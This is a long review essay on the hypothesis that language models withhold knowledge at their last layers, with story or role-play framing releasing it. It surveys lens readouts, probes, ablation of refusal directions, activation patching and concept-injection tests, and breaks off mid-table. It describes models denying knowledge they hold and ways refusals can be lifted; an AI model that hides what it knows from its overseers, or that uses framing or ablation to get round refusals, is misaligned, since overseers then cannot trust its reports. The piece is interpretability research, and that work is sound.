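# Do language models withhold knowledge at their last layers, and can fiction or role-play release it?

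## The claim, its rivals and the tools for testing them

Large language models sometimes refuse a question, hedge, or deny having an answer, but then answer the same question when it is part of a story or when they are assigned a role. The late-layer clamp hypothesis is one explanation. It holds that the answer forms inside the network in both cases, but a mechanism near the output keeps it out of the text until the framing (the context around an unchanged question) changes. If the hypothesis is right, some refusals and denials conceal knowledge that has already reached the network's late layers. This matters to anyone who judges a model by its answers or trains one to withhold dangerous information.

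Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, report a denial that fits the idea well. They added a pattern for a concept, such as bread or death, to the internal state of an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, during an earlier turn of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether it detected an injected concept. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, against 0.2% without an injection. But a readout of the model's 64 layers, the successive steps of its processing, showed a strong "yes" signal that peaked around layers 58 to 62 and fell sharply in the last two or three. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could detect such tampering, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and only 0.8% without one. This looks a lot like a clamp, but it isn't proof of one, because the researchers observed the late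 drop without intervening on its cause.

The hypothesis sounds like a single statement, but it bundles four, and any of them could be false while the others hold:

1. The network represents the content while it processes the question that it evades.
2. Something blocks that content, which would otherwise reach the output.
3. The block acts in the last layers.
4. Framing lifts the block and does not create the content.

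Suppression keeps content out of the answer while the network still represents it, whereas erasure removes the content during training, so no story can bring it back. A block halfway through the network would still be suppression and a safety concern, even though it would not be in the last layers.

"Blocks" also needs care, because late layers routinely suppress tokens. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) counted "suppression neurons", units whose output lowers the scores of particular tokens, in the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi model families. The final layers had the highest density of them in every model. The researchers guess that these neurons clear away leftover features, rule out invalid tokens or reduce overconfidence. GPT-2 and Pythia are plain text predictors that nobody trained to refuse anything, so late suppression alone does not indicate a safety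 mechanism.

Changes in the late layers may even make the answer correct. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) followed 17 models and found that their middle layers briefly favour the wrong answer, often the unsafe one, before the late layers correct it. Anyone who took the middle layers of those models for what the model "really" knows would mistake that wrong answer for its knowledge.

### Rival explanations

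The simplest rival explanation is that the model denies having the answer because it doesn't have it. Finding the right answer in the middle of the network doesn't refute this. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Both kinds of answer stayed improbable for many layers, then started to become more likely at the same layer. The right answer's appearance is evidence of knowledge only if it becomes more probable than the wrong ones.

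Ignorance explains why a language model denies knowing something, but not why it gives an answer in a story. Confabulation, which is fluent content not drawn from knowledge, can explain the answer. A model asked for a scene in which a character reveals a secret will write a secret whether or not it knows one. Confabulation doesn't strictly require ignorance, since a model could know the correct answer and still write something else because it makes a better plot.

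A third possibility is that the model holds the answer, but its middle layers determine whether it will give it, and the last layers only put that decision into words. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) gives this some support. It compares 134 pairs of prompts in Qwen3.5-9B, which corrects a false premise that stands alone but goes along with the same premise inside a routine task. The internal states of the two runs overlap at layers 3 to 7, are furthest apart at layers 11 to 23, and move slightly closer at layers 27 to 31 while staying distinct. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found something similar in two models of 8 billion parameters, where the probability of refusing a hazardous question builds gradually from around layer 11, about a third of the way through.

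Finally, the late drop could be an artefact of the readout. The tools that translate a middle layer into words rely on assumptions about how that layer encodes words. Where those assumptions are wrong, a signal can seem to appear or vanish without a corresponding change in the model's computation.

These explanations can coexist. The same model might withhold a dangerous answer through a decision in its middle layers and confabulate when asked about its inner life.

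### From text to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them for GPT-2). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position and seems to handle much of the factual recall.

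Both parts read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their results to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its contribution. The final vector is therefore the original token's vector plus everything that every layer has added. This has a consequence for the clamp: a layer has no delete key. To silence an answer, a late layer must either add something that cancels it or add something else that outweighs it.

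At the end, a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, converts the last vector into one score per token. These scores are the logits, $z_i$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. All of this therefore concerns one token at a time, while a refusal or an answer may run to several sentences. Experimenters use single tokens as stand-ins for the whole response, such as "yes", the letter of a multiple-choice option, or the "I" that opens "I cannot". These stand-ins are imperfect. For example, "I" also opens "I think the answer is".

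### Where a block could come from

Pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text, yields a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues the next-token training on example conversations, which include model refusals for the model to imitate.
- **Preference optimisation** uses comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. One route trains a separate reward model on the comparisons and then optimises the assistant against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.
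- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model produce its own responses, scores them with a reward model or an automatic check, and reinforces whatever scored well. The reward-model route of preference optimisation is one form of it.

None of these objectives specifies which layers should change or whether the unwanted content should be erased. The DPO loss, for instance, depends only on the gap between the two responses. Training can widen that gap by making the refusal more likely while leaving the network's stored information about the answer unchanged. Post-training could therefore plausibly produce suppression, but this doesn't show at which layers it would occur.

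The natural way to test whether alignment training causes late-layer withholding is to compare an assistant with its own base model, but studies often omit this comparison. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of withheld cultural knowledge, used classifiers on the internal states of seven aligned models and found that the information was encoded in early layers and inverted in late ones. It included no base model in that analysis, so the inversion could predate alignment training.

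### Reading the middle layers

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a post called *interpreting GPT*. Since every layer adds to the same stream, one can take the stream at an intermediate layer and apply the model's final output map to it early:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

Here LN is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector, and a softmax turns the result into probabilities. In GPT-2, the lens shows nonsense in the earliest layers, then shallow guesses of the right word class, then better guesses. In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 correctly repeats the rare word "plasma" from earlier in a passage, but at the point of prediction the lens shows the word only in the very last layers. The network had kept enough information to copy the word in a form the lens does not pick up, so an answer may be present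 even when the logit lens does not show it.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out what the shortcut leaves out. The true output depends on $h_\ell$ plus the sum of everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets that sum to zero. If the later layers add something substantial on average, zero is a poor stand-in. Layers can also encode the same feature differently. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

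$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution, while the model stays frozen.

The two lenses have roughly opposite weaknesses for testing the clamp hypothesis. If the last layers lower the score of "yes" by a fixed amount on every prompt, the logit lens does not correct for it. It will show "yes" high in the middle layers and falling at the end, and the fall will look like a reaction to the question. Belrose and colleagues did measure a systematic bias towards some tokens in the logit lens. The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, so if its training conversations are full of refusals, it may learn the late refusal as part of the translation. It would then show a refusal at a layer where the network has not yet produced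 one. A late drop that appears under both lenses is therefore better evidence than a drop under only one.

A partial workaround is to train the tuned lens only on the base model, so that it cannot learn the assistant's refusals. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B transferred well to Vicuna 13B, an assistant built from that model.

### Why a falling probability can mislead

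Suppose only two next tokens matter, one that begins the answer and one that begins a refusal. All other tokens have far lower logits, which don't change. At a middle layer, the answer token has a logit of 4 and the refusal token has 2. At the last layer, the answer token has 5 and the refusal token has 8.

| Layer | Answer logit | Refusal logit | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
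| Last, refusal promoted | 5 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Last, answer pushed down | −1 | 2 | 0.05 |

With two candidates, the softmax depends only on the difference between their logits. At the middle layer the answer leads by 2, so its probability is $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. At the last layer it trails by 3, so its probability is $1/(1+e^{3}) \approx 0.05$. The answer's probability falls even though its logit rises, because the refusal's logit rises much more. A plot of probabilities would show only the fall, which could be misread as evidence that the last layers lowered the answer's logit.

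In the table's bottom row, the answer's probability also ends at 0.05, but here the answer's score falls from 4 to −1 and the refusal's doesn't change. Probabilities alone don't distinguish this case from the one where the refusal is promoted. Both are suppression in the sense that matters for safety, because the answer remains in the network but doesn't appear in the text. Undoing the suppression means finding whatever writes the refusal in the first case, and whatever cancels the answer in the second.

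So a study of late suppression should report the logits of both tokens relative to a baseline. Without one, a rise in a logit means nothing, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The average logit over the vocabulary is a reasonable baseline.

The choice of measure also affects the results of experiments that intervene on the network. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares probability with logit difference, the gap between two tokens' logits, and argues that probability can miss components that suppress an answer. If the answer's probability is already near zero, even a strongly suppressing component can't lower it much further.

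### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs). A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh_\ell + b)$, where $h_\ell$ is the activations at layer $\ell$ and $g$ converts the score into a prediction. An accurate probe shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that the probe may have detected a correlate or learned the task by itself. One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does. Failure is even less informative, because the information may be in a form too complicated for the probe. Erasure is therefore hard to establish, since failing to find the answer is only weak evidence that it was erased.

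To learn what the model uses, one has to change something. Ablation removes a component, or a single direction from the residual stream. Removing the direction $w$ means subtracting the part of the vector that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If a model gives the answer once a component suspected of blocking it is removed, that component was affecting the output. But removing whole layers is least reliable at the end of the model, where the clamp hypothesis needs testing. Lad and colleagues could delete a middle layer, or swap two neighbouring ones, with modest harm, whereas swapping the last two layers of Pythia models wrecked the output. A strange answer after removing the final layers could therefore be released knowledge or damage. Targeted ablations are more convincing, especially when compared with ablations of randomly chosen components of the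 same size.

Steering adds a vector instead of removing one, giving $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector $v$ is often the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. When those sets are refused and answered prompts, $v$ is the refusal direction. Steering can show that a direction influences behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. The vector may also add content of its own, which makes it hard to tell whether the model already had that content. Steering is also unreliable across models. Da Silva and colleagues tried three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many of the models showed no improvement or got worse.

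Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites chosen activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the method isolates whatever depends on it.

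For the clamp, the two runs would be the same question with and without a story around it. Copying activations from the answered run into the refused run tests whether they are sufficient to release the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the overwritten activations were necessary for it. The two tests can disagree. If either of two components is enough to produce a refusal, disabling only one leaves the refusal in place, and the test misses a real block. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup components that take over when the main one fails, in one case compensating for about 70% of the lost effect.

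Patching a single late layer cannot show which layer blocks the answer. The residual stream at layer 60 includes the output of the 59 layers before it, so if copying it from the framed run releases the answer, the block could have been at any of those earlier layers. Sweeping the patch from early layers to late ones shows where it starts to work. If the middle layers determine whether the model answers, a patch just after that point should release the answer, but if the last layers block it, only a very late patch should work.

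Even this test could miss a late clamp. The middle layers might produce a marker for "this is fiction" that switches the clamp off, and a middle-layer patch would copy that marker too. Ruling out this possibility requires a second experiment that leaves the refused run unchanged up to its last layers and disables only the suspected block there.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Middle layers during the evasive answer | Disabling a suspected block in the last layers | Content that appears under a new framing |
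|---|---|---|---|
| Late-layer clamp | The right answer leads the wrong ones, with no refusal settled yet | Releases the answer, with no change to the prompt | Correct, and the same answer that the middle layers favoured |
| Ignorance (or erasure) | No lead for the right answer beyond what control probes show | Releases guesses or nonsense | Correct no more often than guessing |
| Middle-layer decision | The answer may be readable, but the refusal is already building | Does little, while a change in the middle layers releases the answer | Correct |
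| Confabulation | No stable link to what the framed answer will contain | Does not reproduce the framed answer | Fluent, shaped by the story, and liable to change when the story does |
| Readout artefact | The answer's lead depends on the choice of lens | Does not release the answer | No prediction |

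## Correct answers that fade in the last layers

It is easier to start looking for late-layer suppression with harmless questions, because the researcher knows the right answer and post-training is unlikely to have trained the model to withhold it. With dangerous questions, nobody knows in advance whether the model has the answer. If correct answers to harmless questions also fade in the last layers, then similar late changes in reports about internal states and in answers to cultural questions may have little to do with safety training.

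### Counting letters

Letter counting is the clearest example of a late fade. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave twelve Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the right answers split evenly between 1, 2 and 3. The models did little better than guessing. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly.

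Yet the networks do represent the count. Linear probes read it from the last token of the word with over 80% accuracy at most layers, on words that were absent from their training data, and whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. The researchers then applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers and followed this gap from layer to layer:

$$\Delta_p = p(\text{answer given}) - p(\text{correct answer})$$

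In Qwen2.5-3B, most of the widening happened in the last two layers. The next-to-last MLP added about 4 percentage points, the final layer's attention heads 9 and the final MLP 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the final MLP added nearly all of it, about 7.5 points. Base and instruction-tuned models have very similar profiles, so post-training is probably not the cause.

Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress the right answer. The gap alone can't establish that, because it would also widen if the wrong answer became more likely. They also chose only cases where the model answered wrongly, so the gap had to end up positive. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raises the probability of the habitual "1" by about 30%, so it may be more accurate to say that a default answer overtakes the right one.

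Some information about the count is also lost before it reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Probe accuracy at that token stays below 80% in Qwen2.5-3B, whereas probes on individual tokens exceed 90% in the early layers. A weakened signal could be outweighed by a strong default even if nothing blocks it.

One result does look like active opposition to the correct answer. Copying the output of one final-layer head from a counting prompt into another pushed Qwen2.5-3B away from the first prompt's correct answer, by 10–15% of the difference between the two runs. The study identified the components involved but did not run the direct test, which would be to switch off the final MLP and check whether the model gives the right count.

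### Answers the model is told not to give

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang et al., 2023) deliberately induced suppression by asking Llama-2 chat models to complete factual statements truthfully while forbidding them to use the correct word. The models often gave a wrong answer instead. The researchers split one model into 1,057 components (1,024 attention heads, 32 MLPs and the initial embedding) and ranked them by how much each one helped to keep the forbidden word out. About 35 of them were enough to reproduce the full effect, so even an explicit order to withhold one word acted through many parts of the model. These components worked in varied ways, and many relied on crude rules that could misfire.

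A later study of the same kind of instruction, *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), found that probes could still detect the suppressed concept in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored 0.90 to 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The instruction therefore hadn't erased the concept, which isn't very surprising, since an instruction to avoid a concept has to refer to it.

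### False premises that slip through

Most real requests contain no such order. A user might ask for a summary of a speech that nobody gave, and the model might write one. *Knowing but Not Correcting* measured how often this happens with 300 false premises and eight models. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the premises when they stood alone but 10.0% when they were part of a routine task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correction rate fell from 99.0% to 68.3%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 90% of the premises it corrected in isolation went uncorrected in the task version.

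Those isolated corrections are good evidence that the models had the knowledge. The internal evidence is weaker. In Qwen3.5-9B, the activations at the false claim were nearly identical in the two versions (cosine similarity above 0.99), and surprisal, which measures how improbable the words were to the model, correlated at 0.96. But the claim was worded the same way in both versions, so similar activations would be expected anyway. Surprisal is also a poor measure of whether a model has spotted an error, because an obscure truth can be as improbable as a false claim. The task versions also included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, so some of the "suppression" may just be the models following that instruction.

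The study's results suggest that the decision to correct is made in the middle layers. Steering Qwen3.5-9B at a single layer, with a vector derived from corrected and uncorrected prompts, raised its correction rate from 0% to 58.2%. Steering worked best at layer 11 and less well at later layers. In a separate comparison, the learned vector reached 50%, compared with 10% for a random one. The vector also cut accuracy on 233 hard exam questions from 77.6% to 61.0%. On LLaMA3.1-8B, the correction rate rose less, from 39.6% to 53.7%.

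However, a second method from the same study intervenes only at the final layer and still reaches 32.8% on Qwen3.5-9B. It locates the false claim in the prompt and adds the average activation over that claim to the position where the model is generating text. This reintroduces information about the claim rather than removing a block, so its success is compatible with a decision made in an earlier layer. The layer where a repair works is therefore weak evidence of where the failure began.

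Davide and Collovà (2026) examine the competition between a truth and a falsehood more directly in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*. They gave Minerva-7B-Instruct, an Italian-English model, 25 facts in five framings. The model accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods when a question presupposed them, such as one asking for the population of London, capital of France. When the prompt stated the falsehood and asked for the truth, the model accepted only one to four. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because a question about population doesn't ask which city is the capital.

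In all 18 cases, the true answer was among the ten likeliest tokens at some layer between 61% and 94% of the way through the network. The researchers measured this with a Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that accounts for what the later layers typically do to a vector. Word association could explain part of this result, since "capital of France" suggests "Paris" whether or not the model checks the claim.

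They then took the 25 prompts, across all framings, where the output was wrong but the truth was readable, and removed the direction for the *false* word throughout that range of layers. This produced the right answer in 11 of the 25 cases and made three answers worse, while removing a random direction corrected none. In those 11 cases, removing the false word's direction was enough to bring out the truth, which suggests that the falsehood had outweighed it. A probe for truth was 77% accurate at layer 10, but removing its direction corrected nothing.

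### Patching in a refusal

*Squish and Release* (Oh and Attie, 2026) reports the result that looks most like a late clamp. The researchers wrote 500 chains of prompts, each built on one false premise from a different field. The second prompt uses the premise as an assumption in a professional task, the next two build on it, and the fifth asks for legal documents that treat it as established. The researchers graded every reply from OLMo-2 7B by hand. A reply counted as a detection if the model refused or corrected the premise first, as partial if it hedged and then did the task, and as absorption if it simply complied.

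At the fifth prompt, Oh and Attie replaced part of the model's residual stream with activations saved from a prompt that it had firmly rejected. Doing this in layers 24–31, the last quarter of the network, moved 468 of the 500 chains (93.6%) away from full compliance. The same replacement in layers 0–7, 8–15 or 16–23 moved none. They take this to mean that the model had detected the false premise all along, but conversational pressure had hidden this.

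A simpler explanation is that layer 31 is the last layer, so a vector replaced there goes straight to the output map. The first token of the reply then comes from the rejected prompt, whatever the network computed about the premise, and a reply that opens like a refusal will often continue as one. After an earlier replacement, the remaining layers can draw on the rest of the prompt through attention and rebuild the compliant state. This could produce 93.6% in the last quarter and 0% everywhere else without any late block.

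The choice of replacement activations helps to separate the two readings:

| Source of the activations copied into layers 24–31 | Chains moved off full compliance | Full detections |
|---|---|---|
| A war-crimes order that the model refused | 383 of 500 (76.6%) | 63 |
| Two detected false premises, first run | 310 of 500 (62.0%) | 218 |
| The same two false premises, later run | 227 of 500 (45.4%) | Not given |
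| True premises matched to those two | 0 of 500 | 0 |

The war-crimes order moved the most chains, but it has nothing to do with epidemiology or antitrust law, so it can't have carried a judgement about the chains' premises. In a smaller trial on 50 chains, prompts that broke a procedural rule released none, while most prompts that involved serious harm to people released 92–94%. This pattern tracks how strongly the model refuses. Most of the 76.6% are partial results, in which the model hedged and then produced the document anyway, and Oh and Attie class such replies as failures. Only 12.6% of the chains ended in a full detection.

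The bottom row is their best evidence. The true-premise activations did nothing, so disturbing the last layers isn't enough to break compliance, and the content of the patch matters. But the model had presumably accepted the true premises and was about to carry out the task, whereas it was about to object to the false ones. The control therefore doesn't show whether the false-premise activations contain "this premise is false" or only the beginnings of an objection. The false-premise patches did yield many more full detections than the war-crimes patch, 218 against 63, which could mean that they carry something closer to a correction, though not necessarily one about the premise at hand.

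The study reports no experiment that patches the same refusal into chains whose premises are true, although the benchmark includes matched true premises. If a model patched this way "detected" errors that aren't there, that would show the patch induces objections. If it complied, the case for a hidden judgement would be much stronger.

It is also unclear how often there was any detection to restore. The model caught the false premise at the second prompt in only 52 of the 500 chains. The researchers didn't ask the model about each premise directly, so for most of the other chains there is no evidence that it ever recognised the error. The patch "restores" detection in 468 chains, many more than those in which the model had shown it could detect the error.

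The figures for the unpatched model don't agree either. The abstract gives 99.8% compliance at the fifth prompt, while the main text gives 89.6%, which is also the figure for the second prompt. A chart caption puts detection at 7.4%, or 37 chains. Depending on which figure is right, the supposed collapse in detection between the second and fifth prompts was a fall from 10.4% to almost nothing, a fall of three points, or no change.

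Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, gives a broader warning about such experiments. Tai wrapped maths problems in distracting material that made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B give wrong answers, then copied in activations from a clean run of the same problem. For one type of wrapper, a puzzle, this patch recovered the right answer in 47% of cases on Qwen and 39% on Llama. But in both models the copied activations had no large advantage over random vectors, so the patch had found a good place to disrupt the error without showing where the answer was stored. Tai recommends repeating a successful patch with random activations, zeros and activations from another layer. Oh and Attie's true-premise control partly serves this purpose, since it rules out mere disruption.

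### A transplant works where a vector fails

Even when researchers can locate an answer inside a model, getting the model to output it can be hard. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, tested this with a preregistered experiment, setting the criteria for success before collecting data. The model is tiny (8 layers and 25.7 million parameters) and was trained only on artificial problems about cause and effect. In some of these problems, the correlation in the evidence points the opposite way from the true effect. In those cases the model follows the correlation, even though probes can read the causal structure from its activations.

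Xun ran each problem a second time with the evidence blanked out, then copied the activations at the evidence positions in layers 2 and 3 into the original run. A release ratio measures the effect:

$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{original}}{\text{blanked} - \text{original}}$$

Each term is the slope of the model's answers as the question's input changes. At $R = 1$, the patched model behaves just like the one given no misleading evidence. $R$ averaged 0.89, but only 48 of the 608 problems met the conditions for the test. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), an earlier study of the same model, found that such transplants work from layer 0 to layer 6 and fail only at the last layer.

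This result fits a cause in earlier layers better than suppression at the last layer, with two reservations. The transplant may fail at the last layer because of the architecture, since nothing at the evidence positions can affect the answer after the final round of attention. The transplant also removes the misleading evidence, so it may restore the right answer by removing a competing one, much as deleting the false word did in Minerva.

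Next, Xun replaced the transplant with a steering vector added at the same site. At full strength, it reduced the model's bias towards the correlation from 0.382 to 0.264, but the preset threshold for success was 0.08. Calculating a separate vector for each problem made almost no difference. Another version used a detector to decide when to intervene, but the detector triggered on none of the 2,400 responses that needed intervention. So when steering fails to release an answer in a larger model, that alone is weak evidence that the answer is absent or that the researchers chose the wrong layer.

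### Answers that appear only at the end

All these studies look for a correct answer that is already visible before the last layers, but for many facts it isn't. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and checked at each layer whether the first token of the reference answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens. In models from five families, between 26.8% (Mistral-7B) and 93.4% (Pythia-6.9B) of the answers never met this criterion at any intermediate layer. The choice of lens hardly mattered on Qwen2.5-7B, where the logit lens gave 85.9% and the tuned lens 85.7%. If an answer first takes the lead in the final layer, that layer cannot be suppressing it.

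Gao calls this "late crystallization", but the measure treats an answer that first enters the top ten at the final layer the same as one that never enters. The models were base models that chose the right option only 19–22% of the time on the multiple-choice version of the test, so in many of the cases the answer probably never entered the top ten. In Gao's control task, Pythia and Gemma both score 100% "late" on classifying the sentiment of a review, which they can't do without worked examples. Gao excludes them from the comparison for this reason, but the same objection applies to factual questions that a model can't answer.

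The first-token rule also misses correct answers that begin with a different word. The MechLens percentages are therefore best read as upper limits on how often a fact becomes visible only at the end. The limit may be much lower for assistants. In a pilot on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the figure dropped from 85.9% to 37.3%.

Layer-contrast methods come at the same question from another side. The best known, DoLa, scores a candidate token $x$ by how much the later layers have raised it:

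$$\log p_{\text{final}}(x) - \log p_{\text{early}}(x)$$

DoLa is based on the idea that later layers add factual knowledge, so exaggerating their contribution should make answers more accurate. If the later layers mainly pushed correct answers down, DoLa would make answers less accurate. Gao found that it helped, but very unevenly. It raised multiple-choice accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B from 22.2% to 27.8%, a relative gain of 25.4%. The relative gain was 11.4% on Mistral-7B and only 1.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy fell in a preliminary test on the instruction-tuned Qwen. Da Silva and colleagues also found DoLa unreliable across model families, along with two other methods.

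These gains are weak evidence about the last few layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, DoLa nearly always selected layer 0 or 1 as the early layer, so it compared the final prediction with something close to the raw input. Still, DoLa's uneven results are evidence against any general rule that late layers add truth or remove it.

### Ordinary reasons for a late change

Models often lower a token's score as part of getting the answer right. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied two models of 160 million parameters on a task where the wrong answer is a name that the text has already repeated. It identified 14 or 15 attention heads in each model that lower that name's score. These heads became strongly helpful during training. A lens would show this correction as a likely word becoming less probable.

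A late fall in the right answer's probability can also reflect the text the model has just processed. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, appended either the right or the wrong answer to 300 factual questions and measured the right token's share of the two answer tokens' combined probability. With the wrong answer appended, the share fell to 0.08 in LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, at 85–91% of the way through the network. Marín calls this active suppression, but also suggests that the model reinforces whichever token it is processing. The second description fits the data better, because the share rose to between 0.77 and 0.90 with the right answer appended. Besides, the model is predicting what comes after the answer at that position, so a low share for the right token need not mean that the model is rejecting it.

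Then there is caution. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, which makes confident mistakes expensive. Suppose that the middle layers favour one of two answers with probability 0.9, but are right only 60% of the time. The average penalty is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.9 + 0.4 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.98$$

If a late layer lowers the favoured answer to 0.6, the penalty becomes

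$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

Training therefore rewards the late layer for lowering the probability of an answer that is usually correct. This would fit Lad and colleagues' guess that suppression neurons reduce overconfidence.

Something similar could explain the letter counts. If the count reaches the prediction position only as a weak and unreliable signal, defaulting to a common answer such as "1" may improve predictions on ordinary text, even though it fails on a test where 1, 2 and 3 are equally common answers. Switching off the final MLP would then make the models rely on that signal more often, but the count they give would not necessarily be right.

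## Denials about the model's own internal states

The closest known match for a late-layer clamp appears when models answer questions about themselves. Post-training often gives an assistant a stock reply that, as an AI, it has no thoughts or feelings to report. Usually nobody can check this reply, because nobody knows the right answer. Some researchers get around this by planting something in the network and asking the model whether it can detect it.

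### Planting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this method, concept injection, in 2025. The experimenter builds a vector for a concept such as bread, for instance by subtracting the model's average activations on unrelated words from its activations on a prompt about bread. The experimenter then steers the model by adding this vector at a chosen layer, and asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Reporting an injection counts as detection, and naming the right concept counts as identification. Detection is more informative, because a model steered towards bread tends to mention bread anyway, but nothing in a bread vector refers to injections. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did both in about 20% of trials, and almost never reported an injection when there was none.

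Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made the test stricter by removing the steering vector before they asked the question. They steered layers 21–42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening message and a prewritten reply. A trace of the concept could still reach the answer through attention, because a transformer caches intermediate results from earlier tokens and uses them to process later ones. Since the researchers had written the reply, the model couldn't infer the injection from strange things it had said. They measured the probability of "yes" directly, averaging over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector.

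A document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while increasing the false positive rate by only 0.6 percentage points. The document explained how a model can access its earlier states when processing later tokens, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

### The late drop

The "yes" signal first appears in the logit lens around layer 48, several layers above the last injected one, and in the best conditions it approaches 100% before it falls. This late drop occurs under every prompt the researchers tried, though more of the signal remains when the prompt includes the document.

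The drop may not be specific to denial, and it may have little to do with the injection. In an earlier version of the experiment, which Theia Pearson-Vogel reported under the name vgel in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025), the probability of "yes" fell in the final two layers in every scenario. Even without an injection, it rose and then fell by a smaller amount in the late layers.

In the identification test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and measured how much its preferred number revealed about which concept had been injected. This information peaked at layers 61–62 and then dropped too. They left the "no injection" option out of the calculation, so a simple push towards "no" can't explain that drop. Perhaps the last layers of this model blur many kinds of prediction.

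*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) gives better evidence that the earlier rise is specific to questions about an injection. It examined trials in which two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, denied an injection. The ratio of "yes" to "no" was far above normal in the middle layers and fell in the late ones. On ordinary questions whose answer is "no", an injection mostly left the ratio at or below normal. So something in these models responds to the combination of an injection and a question about it, even when the answer is a denial.

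Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the late drop, none of which they tested:

- Post-training may have penalised claims of unusual abilities or self-awareness.
- Pretraining may be enough by itself, since its text rarely shows an AI reporting accurately on its own activations.
- The question may be so unlike anything in training that the model falls back on a cautious "no".

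A comparison with the base model would help to separate the first explanation from the other two.

### What the prompt changed

The researchers tested every combination of four ways of describing the injection and six choices of background text. They scored each combination by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the "yes" rate with an injection and the "no" rate without one. Chance is 50%. With no background text, balanced accuracy was 50.1% for the question about injected thoughts and 68% for a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. Adding meaningless Latin filler raised the score on the vaguer question to 84%.

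Filler text can't have taught the model anything about introspection. Technical talk about the model's internals may trigger a trained denial that the vague question avoids. But the vague question may also be easier. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a model still influenced by "death" could answer that some concept seems salient without detecting that anybody had interfered with it.

The document also had very different effects in different models:

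| Model | Balanced accuracy, no document | With the document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
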